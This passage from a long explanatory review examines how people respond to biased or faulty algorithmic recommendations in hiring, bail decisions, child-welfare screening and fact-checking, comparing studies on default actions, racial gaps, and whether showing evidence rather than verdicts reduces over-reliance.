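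Wilson and colleagues suggest that these people recognised the familiar bias but not the unfamiliar one. This is plausible, and if it's true, bias training should cover more than the usual stereotypes. But the team found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and didn't test the explanation. People may instead have noticed both biases but objected to only one, because they felt less uneasy about a recommendation that helped minority candidates.

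Participants gave a single rating for all the recommendations after seeing them, so someone might have followed the AI in the first two screens and only then decided it was no good. Still, together with the Greek teachers, who leaned against AI grading but left more of its harsh error uncorrected, these studies are a reason not to treat staff scepticism as a safeguard.

### The implicit association test as a remedy

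An *implicit association test* measures how fast people sort words and faces (or surnames) into categories. If someone is faster when White faces share a response key with words like "competent" than when Black faces do, the test records a stronger association between White people and competence. Some employers use the test in unconscious bias training. Half of Wilson's participants took one on race and status before screening résumés, and the other half afterwards.

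HR Dive reports that bias "dropped 13%" among people who started with the test. The figure comes from one of several comparisons, in which participants comparing White and Black candidates for high-status jobs chose mostly Black candidates 13 percentage points more often if they took the test first. The rise was 12.7 points for Hispanic candidates. The main change for Asian candidates was in low-status jobs, where people chose them 12.6 points less often. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own.

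The gap between high-status and low-status jobs depended on whether people took the test first, and this interaction was the significant result (p = 0.006). The team's statistical model uses the screen without AI as its baseline, so this p-value applies to choices made without a recommendation. The model's coefficients imply the following chances of a mostly White selection on that screen.

| | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
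|---|---|---|
| Screened résumés first | 56% | 35% |
| Took the association test first | 42% | 48% |

People without AI treated the groups equally on average, but these figures also suggest that those who had not just taken a test about race leaned towards White candidates for the well-paid jobs and away from them for the badly paid ones.

A remedy for biased AI should make people follow its bias less. The difference in the recommendations' influence between people who took the test before screening and those who took it afterwards fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). For high-status jobs, switching from moderate bias against White candidates to moderate bias in their favour raised the chance of a mostly White selection by about 61 percentage points among people who screened first and about 37 among those who took the test first. Under severe bias, the figures were 86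 and 75 points. These results justify a larger experiment, but they are too weak to justify employers buying the test as protection against biased AI.

It's also unclear why the test would work. Participants' scores on it did not help predict their choices, so any effect may have come from reminding them of race and stereotypes, or from revealing what the study was about. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of informing people might be just as effective. The screening came minutes after the test, and nobody measured whether the effect lasted until the next day.

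### When people correct the bias

In a German-language experiment, people did resist an algorithm's bias. For *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) asked 260 people, mostly without hiring experience, to review an algorithm's scores for eight applicants to each of two jobs. For half the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants 10 points lower than equally qualified Germans. Participants could change any score with a slider, and they made more changes when the algorithm was biased. On the whole, they raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered the Germans'.

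The display made this much easier than in Wilson's experiment. A score of 70 looks like a mistake next to an 80 for someone with the same degrees and kind of career, whereas a tick for one of two equal candidates doesn't. Participants could also correct one score without rejecting anybody, and they had no four-minute limit.

Even so, only 54 of the 130 people who saw biased scores said afterwards that the algorithm favoured Germans, as did 15 of the 130 who saw fair scores. People who had made more changes were no more likely to report a bias, so some of them probably corrected individual scores without noticing a pattern. In a real company, they would have improved a few decisions but not reported the bias to anyone who could fix the software.

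*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose those who had done well. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The third group's instructions included a warning that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

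The professionals followed both AIs weakly. When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. That is far below the 90% in Wilson's experiment. The applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so the professionals had other reasons to choose between them. They had also seen a list of their own preferences just before they started.

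The discriminatory AI biased the professionals' choices even though they followed its recommendations only weakly. Without AI, they favoured women slightly. The fair AI removed that preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Recommendations that always favour the same group can change who gets selected overall, even when people disregard most of them.

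### Recruiters at work

Field evidence on biased recommendations comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose software suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy. Jobindex's recruiters can use the list or search for candidates themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies (Kaya works at Jobindex). They divided the selection rate for women in the CV database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

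| | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top candidates, where recruiters used the list | 0.71 |
| Candidates that recruiters contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| All candidates contacted, where recruiters used the list | 0.85 |
| All candidates contacted, where recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

Recruiters who used the list reduced the software's gender imbalance, and their own later searches reduced it further. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender, so they couldn't have done this by counting women. They probably judged experience and skills differently from the software. They also contacted about 23 people per vacancy and could look beyond the list, while Wilson's participants had to choose three of the five people they were shown.

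Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produce the fairest lists, since 0.85 is higher than 0.81. However, recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the software's list, and the software's own top candidates were also more balanced for the vacancies where they used it, at 0.71 against roughly 0.68 for the others. Most of the small advantage could therefore come from the type of job. The ratios also compare women and men in the whole database, not just those qualified for the vacancy, so part of the gap may reflect a surplus of vacancies in fields where most candidates are men.

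Wilson and colleagues cite another field study among the conflicting evidence on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) followed a large Swedish food retailer as it introduced algorithmic screening, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs. Diversity fell, which they attribute mainly to how managers and the algorithm interacted rather than to bias in the algorithm.

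In Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, Bursell says that applicants with non-European-sounding names did as well on the tests as others and had a proportionate share of places on the algorithm's list. Recruiters then rejected a disproportionate number of them, but not of women. The outcome had been more diverse when the company's recruiters ran the whole process themselves. Bursell thinks they may have had their own ways of creating a mixed workforce that they couldn't use with the list, but the data don't show why they chose as they did.

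The retailer could find the problem only by comparing the people on its algorithm's list with the people its recruiters invited, because an audit of the algorithm would have found nothing wrong with the list.

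## Scores that come with a default action: bail in Kentucky and child-abuse calls in Allegheny County

Participants in the résumé experiments could ignore a recommendation without explaining why. Some public agencies, however, attach a default action to certain scores, and an official who wants to do something else has to give a reason or get a supervisor's approval.

A judge who hears only "moderate risk" still has to decide whether moderate is too high, whereas a recommended action, like the insurance company's "do not invite", already includes that decision. A recommended action is a *default* if it stands unless the official overrides it. Overriding it may take only a few words on the telephone, but it can get the official into trouble if the case goes badly and people ask why they ignored the system.

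### Kentucky's bail law

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. One option is money bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to leave jail. *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

Between March 2011 and June 2013, court staff in Kentucky used one fixed checklist to rate each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested. A pending case added 7 points, earlier misdemeanour convictions 2, a history of drug or alcohol abuse 2, and an earlier felony conviction 1. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer described the case to a judge by telephone within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the points,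 and the judge decided on bail within a few minutes.

Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after the state's jail and prison population had grown by 45% in a decade. It left the risk checklist unchanged but recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and in practice saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

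The new default differed greatly from what judges had been doing. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, but that judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. Either cut-off was compatible with the same predictions, so the choice of 14 was a policy decision.

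### Separating the recommendation from the score

In a before-and-after comparison of 131,000 first bail decisions, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law contained no recommendation.

But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to skip. Some of the 15 points could therefore come from judges hearing "low risk" for the first time. Albright isolated the recommendation's effect by comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

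After the law, a defendant with 13 points was 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than one with 14. Besides the recommendation, this gap could also reflect the risk level judges heard, which was "moderate" at 13 points and "high" at 14, or the fact that defendants with 14 points more often had a felony conviction. But both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail.

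This subtraction works only if judges had already been hearing the risk levels. To estimate how often they had, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges responded to the label the same way in both periods, they must have used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9). The other 20% of cases could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation's own effect was between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%.

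Those bounds are less precise than they look, because they leave out sampling error and the data from before the law cover less than three months. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant, so the true share of cases in which judges had used the levels could be well above or below 80%.

A second check, which is simpler and more convincing, uses defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points on the checklist. Judges hardly needed the checklist to see that these defendants were low risk, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. New information about risk is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

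### The cost of a visible mistake

Albright argues that the recommendation changed judges' decisions, even though it told them nothing new about the defendant, because it made leniency less risky for them. The public can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well.

Let p be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is rearrested, and B the blame the judge would then face. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when

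p × B > q × D

If q is 0.5, D is 1 and B is 5, the judge demands money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature and halves B to 2.5, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge now releases defendants between 10% and 20% without demanding money, even though the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, gives some support to this account. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct before trial barely changed. The judges returned to normal shortly afterwards. An election gives a judge no new information about a defendant's risk, but it makes a mistake more damaging to the judge if a challenger can point to it.

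Other explanations also fit the Kentucky data. Some judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid the small effort of giving a reason for departing from it, or because they thought they ought to do what the legislature asked. The recommendation may also have given judges new information. They knew that a "moderate" defendant was riskier than a "low" one, but not how risky either was, so a law recommending release for both could have persuaded them that moderate risk was lower than they had assumed.

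The source of the recommendation matters for the same reason. This one came from a statute, which protects a judge from blame far better than a software company's green tick would protect a recruiter. The 30% to 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how recommendations affect decisions in private firms.

### How often judges overrode the default

Even with this effect, judges often overrode the default. Albright's averages imply that they demanded money from just over half of the defendants for whom the law recommended release. The rate varied greatly with the score, from about a quarter of defendants with no points to more than 70% of those with 13. According to a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, the median judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time.

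The brief also reports that the share of defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. This is much smaller than the change in bail terms, presumably because many of the defendants who now avoided money bail would otherwise have paid it. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of a 13-point rise in release without bail had disappeared by early 2016. Judges may have returned to their old habits, though Kentucky had also replaced its checklist in 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool used in many American courts.

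In 2017 Kentucky went further and began releasing low-risk defendants on the basis of the assessment without involving a judge, according to Molyneaux (2024) in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*. Release became a default in the strict sense, since the defendant goes home unless somebody intervenes.

Whether to limit judges' discretion depends on how good their overrides are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so a ban on overrides would also remove some good decisions.

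### Black and white defendants under the same default

Kentucky's default made treatment less equal, even though everyone with the same score got the same recommendation. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined 383,080 bail decisions about male defendants from 2009 to 2013 and found that judges were more likely to override the default when the defendant was Black.

Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. The law raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants. After the law, Black defendants overall were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the default, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because a larger share of Black defendants had high scores.

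Much of this came from differences between judges. Judges in counties with mostly white defendants followed the default more readily than those in counties with more Black defendants, so white defendants benefited more even where each judge treated both groups alike. In the 2019 analysis, these differences explained most of the new gap among low-risk defendants. Among moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained even between those who saw the same judge in the same month.

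That last result may mean that some judges read "moderate risk" differently depending on the defendant's race, but this is less well established than the statewide gap. In the smaller set of cases from 2011 to 2013, differences between judges accounted for about three-quarters of the unequal response, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Which explanation is right matters little to defendants, but the remedies differ. If a few counties are ignoring the default, the state can identify them and ask why.

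### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to contradict the Kentucky result. The PSA uses a defendant's age and roughly eight facts about their criminal history to score three risks: that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, this was either cash bail or a signature bond, for which the defendant only signs a promise to return.

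In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) had court clerks calculate the PSA for every case but give the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge was free to ignore it. In the first 1,891 cases, defendants got a signature bond 74.8% of the time without the printout and 74.4% with it. Imai and colleagues conclude that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' behaviour.

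But the total can stay the same while decisions change in opposite directions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, even when the judge never saw it. Their counts give the following rates of agreement.

| PSA recommendation | Judge agreed, no printout | Judge agreed, with printout |
|---|---|---|
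| Signature bond | 85% of 599 cases | 89% of 613 cases |
| Cash bail | 43% of 344 cases | 52% of 335 cases |
| Either | 70% | 76% |

The printout raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). It seems to have made the judge slightly more lenient where it recommended leniency and harsher where it recommended cash bail, and the two effects cancelled out. That could not happen in Kentucky, because the law there recommended only leniency.

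The two cases also differ in whether the recommendations were more lenient or harsher than the judges. Kentucky's default was far more lenient than its judges, while the Dane County recommendations were harsher than the judge. He or she gave signature bonds in three-quarters of cases, while the PSA recommended them in under two-thirds. Because the Dane County printout contained a recommendation as well as scores, the trial can't show that scores alone have little influence. But no law backed the recommendation, and the judge didn't have to explain departing from it.

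The printout did not make the judge's decisions more accurate; the difference in error rates with and without it was close to zero. Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody learns how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved under a signature bond. But because of the random draw, the share of defendants who would have behaved should be the same with and without the printout, so this unknown share cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

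Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that following the PSA every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues found the opposite, but the studies cover different judges and different algorithms. The Wisconsin comparison also treats unnecessary cash bail and mistaken release as equally serious errors. Officials more worried about crime than about jailing people needlessly would judge the PSA's strict recommendations more favourably. The research group has since run another randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, which *Triage Score* (2026) uses to look for ways to improve the instrument.

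### Allegheny County's screening score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the default pushed officials towards intervening. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to *screen in* a report of possible neglect, which means sending someone to investigate, or screen it out. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records of earlier welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health.

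For each child, the tool estimates the chance that the county will later place the child outside the home and the chance of another report. It converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20. The worker sees only the highest score in the family, so if the children's highest scores are 15 for a new report and 17 for placement, the screen shows 17.

When any child's placement score was 18 or more, Allegheny's tool marked the case as a "mandatory" screen-in. The worker could still recommend screening it out, but only a supervisor could approve that. Workers needed no permission to investigate a family with a low score. They already had a reason to intervene, since dismissing a report about a child who is later hurt is a very visible mistake. Allegheny's default reinforced that reason, whereas Kentucky's worked against officials' reasons to be harsh.

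Workers did change their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) compared 12,680 reports from before the tool with 10,946 from its first 17 months. The share screened in rose from 65% to 77% among cases that met the mandatory threshold and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. Investigations also became somewhat more productive. The county offered services to 17% of the investigated families, up from 14%, and linked another 16% to an earlier case, up from 11%.

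### When the displayed score was wrong

For the first two and a half years, some of the scores on the screen were wrong. A fault in the live database queries, which the workers didn't know about, made the tool read certain facts as zero, so a family with several earlier reports might appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones tended to be too low.

Once the county had found the error, analysts could recalculate what each score should have been. Fogliato and colleagues then compared families who should have had the same score, some of whom had appeared on the screen with a different one. Researchers could not ethically have shown workers false scores for real children, so the error gave them a rare chance to see how professionals respond to false scores.

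Workers were more likely to investigate families whose displayed scores were too low, although following the screen would have led them to investigate fewer of these families. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher for them than for families with the same correct score and an accurate display. If workers investigated half of the families with accurate displays, for example, they would investigate about 63% of those with understated scores. Where the displayed score was too high, the odds were about 19% higher.

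Below the mandatory threshold the tool recommended nothing, so workers had no instruction to follow or reject, and this result doesn't show that they detected 70% of the errors, or any other percentage. The fault also wasn't random. Families with a long history had more facts for it to erase, and they may have been in more danger than their corrected scores suggested. The outcomes suggest they were, because once investigated, families with understated scores had 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

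The results rule out blind obedience to the score, but they don't show that anyone noticed a score was wrong. A worker who read the file, formed a view of the family and gave the score only a little weight would have produced the same pattern.

The mandatory mark tests the default more directly, with mixed results. Among families who should have had the mark, workers screened in about the same share whether or not it appeared. So the rise from 65% to 77% can't be due only to the supervisor's approval, though workers still saw fairly high scores for most of the unmarked families.

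The opposite error, where the mark appeared by mistake, is more worrying. In those cases the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high, and the investigations that followed seemed less likely to lead to services. Over-reliance could produce this pattern if workers found it easier to investigate a family than to ask a supervisor for permission not to. But there were only 41 such cases, and neither result met the paper's standard of statistical significance.

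### What the workers could see

Workers had good information for judging a family themselves. They had spoken to the caller, who might describe an injury or an empty fridge that no county database records. They could also open the records behind the score, which showed the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. They also had time. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that handling a call and writing it up took 25 to 35 minutes on average, compared with four minutes for five résumés in Wilson's experiment.

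Many workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues wonder whether people trained with the score would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior workers, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with junior workers, who had only worked with it. When families had the same displayed score and similar circumstances, senior workers screened in far more of them than junior workers did. Junior workers' decisions followed the score more closely.

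But the researchers found no evidence that seniors were better at compensating for the faulty scores. This counts somewhat against the idea that experience without the tool protected families, and makes access to the full record look more important. It's also unclear whose decisions were better overall. Juniors followed the score more closely, which could mean that they relied on it too much, or that seniors were investigating families who didn't need it.

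### Race and the comparison with the score alone

In Kentucky, discretion widened the gap between Black and white defendants, but in Allegheny it narrowed the gap between Black and white children, at least compared with letting the tool decide. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues in which workers' judgement reduced the difference in screen-in rates from 20% to 9%.

The 20% is the difference the algorithm would have produced on its own. Fogliato and colleagues' figures show that it is not the difference before the tool was introduced.

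| | Screened in, a Black child in the family | Screened in, other families | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Highest scores screened in automatically | 66% | 51% | 15 |

Their estimate for the algorithm alone is 15 points instead of 20, probably because the two studies used different cases and definitions. The tool did not change the existing gap, and the workers kept it from growing.

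The gap stayed smaller than the algorithm's mainly because workers based their decisions on many things besides the score, so differences in scores between the groups only partly carried over to decisions. Workers don't seem to have discounted high scores for Black children in particular. The score was linked about equally strongly to the decision for both groups, and at the same score workers were somewhat more likely to investigate a family with a Black child. Cheng and Chouldechova attribute that remaining difference to other features of the cases, including which families the fault had affected.

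Requiring county workers to follow the score more closely would therefore probably have widened the gap, even if every worker treated Black and white families with the same score identically. In Kentucky, stricter adherence would have narrowed the gap from 9.3 points to 3.3.

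## Showing evidence or showing a verdict: fact-checkers and emergency calls

Allegheny's hotline workers could open the county records behind a score, which may be why wrong scores did so little damage. An institution could go further and show assessors the software's evidence but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind. They paid people to check facts, a task where researchers can usually establish the right answer.

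### One assistant, ten displays

The raters judged single sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. One typical sentence states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained fact-checkers had already labelled each of the 1,918 sentences accurate or inaccurate, and their majority view counted as the right answer.

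The team trained a Gemini model to check the same sentences using a search engine. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of the remaining runs that agreed with it became its confidence. For example, if 24 of 40 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 60%.

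Raters could see up to five layers of the assistant's output. *Search results* were its queries and the snippets they returned. *Evidence* was a short list of verbatim quotations from those snippets. *Reasoning* split the sentence into separate claims and explained what the quotations implied for each. *Judgement* was the verdict, and *confidence* was the percentage. The first two layers are close to raw information, while a judgement is decision-ready output.

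Ten groups of about 72 people each saw a different display. One group worked unaided, one saw only search results, and one saw search results and evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of reasoning (always with the evidence behind it), judgement and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two full outputs, one in favour of the sentence being accurate and one against. The instructions warned aided raters that the assistant could mislead them.

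### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, compared with 87.7% of the whole set.

| What raters saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
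| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and judgement helped more when the AI was right, but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong. For a rater who judged all 280 sentences, evidence with reasoning and judgement would have added about 25 correct answers and removed about 18, while evidence alone would have added about 16 and removed none. Raters who saw all of this plus the AI's confidence were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, but still did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

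The harm from the fuller display is better established than the benefit from evidence. The drop of about 16 points is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The overall gain from evidence has a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group and would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Raters with evidence also did not do significantly better overall than raters with the fuller display. The AI was wrong on so few sentences that evidence could have made raters several points worse on them without the experiment detecting it.

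Over-reliance persisted in a further test, in which Jain and colleagues doubled raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters improved from about 61% to 67%, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement still did much worse. The advantage of showing evidence over giving no help shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

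The quotations helped raters, although the search results they came from did not. The assistant had usefully picked out the relevant lines, and raters who saw only search results took the longest of any group. But the quotations weren't neutral, because the assistant had collected them on the way to its final verdict. Raters couldn't see that verdict, though some may have guessed it. If so, the quotations probably did little harm, because they were genuine and a rater could draw the right conclusion from them even when the assistant had not.

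The debate display gave both sides, which might be expected to encourage careful thought. But it contained twice as much text as any other display, and raters may have stopped reading. The team also had not trained the assistant to argue for a given side.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The 280 sentences matter because a sensible manager would give them to people under *routing by confidence*, which means accepting the AI's answer when its confidence is above some threshold and asking a person otherwise. Routing can beat the AI alone only if people do better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low.

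In the DeepMind experiments, Jain and colleagues combined several raters' answers to each sentence by majority vote, which makes human judgement more accurate.

| Who decided | Right on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Raters alone, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, unaided raters otherwise | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, raters with evidence otherwise | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, the majority vote of unaided raters 71.3% and the majority vote of raters shown evidence 84.5%. (The 71.3% in the previous table is for individual raters, and the match is a coincidence.) On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time.

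The rise from 87.7% to 89.3% is good evidence for routing, although the team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which inflates the result a little. The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% is weaker support for showing evidence to raters. The raters who saw evidence worked later than the unaided ones, and many could have gained practice in the earlier experiments. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have raised their accuracy. When the team later tested practised raters without AI help, routing reached 90.3%, so practice may explain much of the second rise.

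Routing the 280 sentences to raters also costs money, since it takes roughly 100 hours at five or six ratings per sentence and about 15 ratings an hour. The raters who saw evidence got about 67 more sentences right than the AI would have.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines routing with a different kind of display. In the study, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, after being shown the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to each statement being true. People shown this number were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o alone. But people did worse than GPT-4o when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between.

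From these results, Agarwal and colleagues predicted how other arrangements would perform, then tested the predictions on new participants.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, no AI | 67.3% |
| People decide everything, one of three AI probabilities shown | 73.2% |
| People decide everything, exact AI probability shown | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% |
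| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% |

The results of the second experiment were within 1.6 points of every prediction. Showing the AI's probability helped a lot when people had to decide every case, but made no detectable difference when the AI decided the high-confidence cases and people decided only the rest. An assessor learns almost nothing from a probability near 50%. Quotations can still be useful in such cases, which may be why evidence helped the DeepMind raters on sentences where the AI's verdict was poor.

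Replacing exact probabilities with three levels barely reduced accuracy. A company that shows recruiters red, amber and green may therefore lose little accuracy on average. However, participants saw the three levels as percentages, not colours, so the experiment doesn't show whether a red label alarms people more than "24%" does.

Routing depends on people and AI making different mistakes. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Seeing the model's confidence led them to rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right, but their predictions did not become more accurate, possibly because they knew little that could make up for the model's errors.

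People also contribute less as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The DeepMind assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a current system might gain less than its 3.6 points from routing and evidence.

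### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues tested four of the displays again with raters from the same pool, many of whom had by then done a lot of fact-checking. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the full output, including judgement and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters.

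The natural explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves. They also had more to lose by following the AI, since deferring to an assistant that is right 60% of the time lowers accuracy more for someone who is right 74% of the time than for someone who is right 67% of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from people who were bad at the task or disliked it leaving the pool, rather than from learning.

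This result suggests that an evidence display tested on beginners may not help experienced staff, and that a full explanation with a verdict may make them perform worse. The result applies only to cases where the AI assistant is weak, so experienced staff could still benefit from a verdict on cases where the AI is much better than they are.

### Passages, explanations and evidence one click away

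An earlier experiment shows that checking claims against raw information takes time. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to check claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some read ten passages from Wikipedia, and others read a short explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. Both groups did better than people with no help, who were right 59% of the time.

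| | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 73% | 74% |
| Right when ChatGPT was right | 79% | 87% |
| Right when ChatGPT was wrong | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | 2.53 | 1.01 |

ChatGPT's explanation cut the time people took by 60% with no loss of overall accuracy, but people were much more likely to be wrong when ChatGPT was wrong. Si and colleagues tried two remedies: showing arguments for and against each claim, and showing the passages together with the explanation. Both reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone. With only 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

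In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict and certainty. Two-thirds of them also saw a written explanation, and everyone could click to open two documents that the AI had used. Participants then chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research.

Almost two-thirds of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, people followed them only 10% to 28% of the time. People seem much more likely to check evidence when it is easy to reach, although these participants also knew that they were there to assess the AI. Those without a written explanation opened the documents more often, so people may partly rely on an explanation in place of the evidence it describes.

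Participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that easy access to evidence kept the explanations from misleading people, but every group had that access, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Rejecting a prediction was also easier than in the DeepMind experiments, because participants could ask for more research instead of committing to the opposite answer.

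In their pilot, Warren and colleagues first asked people to decide whether each claim was true. The participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the team changed the question and added a five-minute limit to direct attention back to the AI. People may not want a verdict when they have readable evidence and enough time.

Evidence can mislead too. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics. A system that selects impressive numbers from a poor source could persuade such readers without stating a conclusion.

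### A flag or an instruction in a mental-health emergency

A verdict answers the question in fact-checking, but in other work someone still has to turn a finding into an action. Software can report only the finding or also recommend what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared these two forms using a biased AI.

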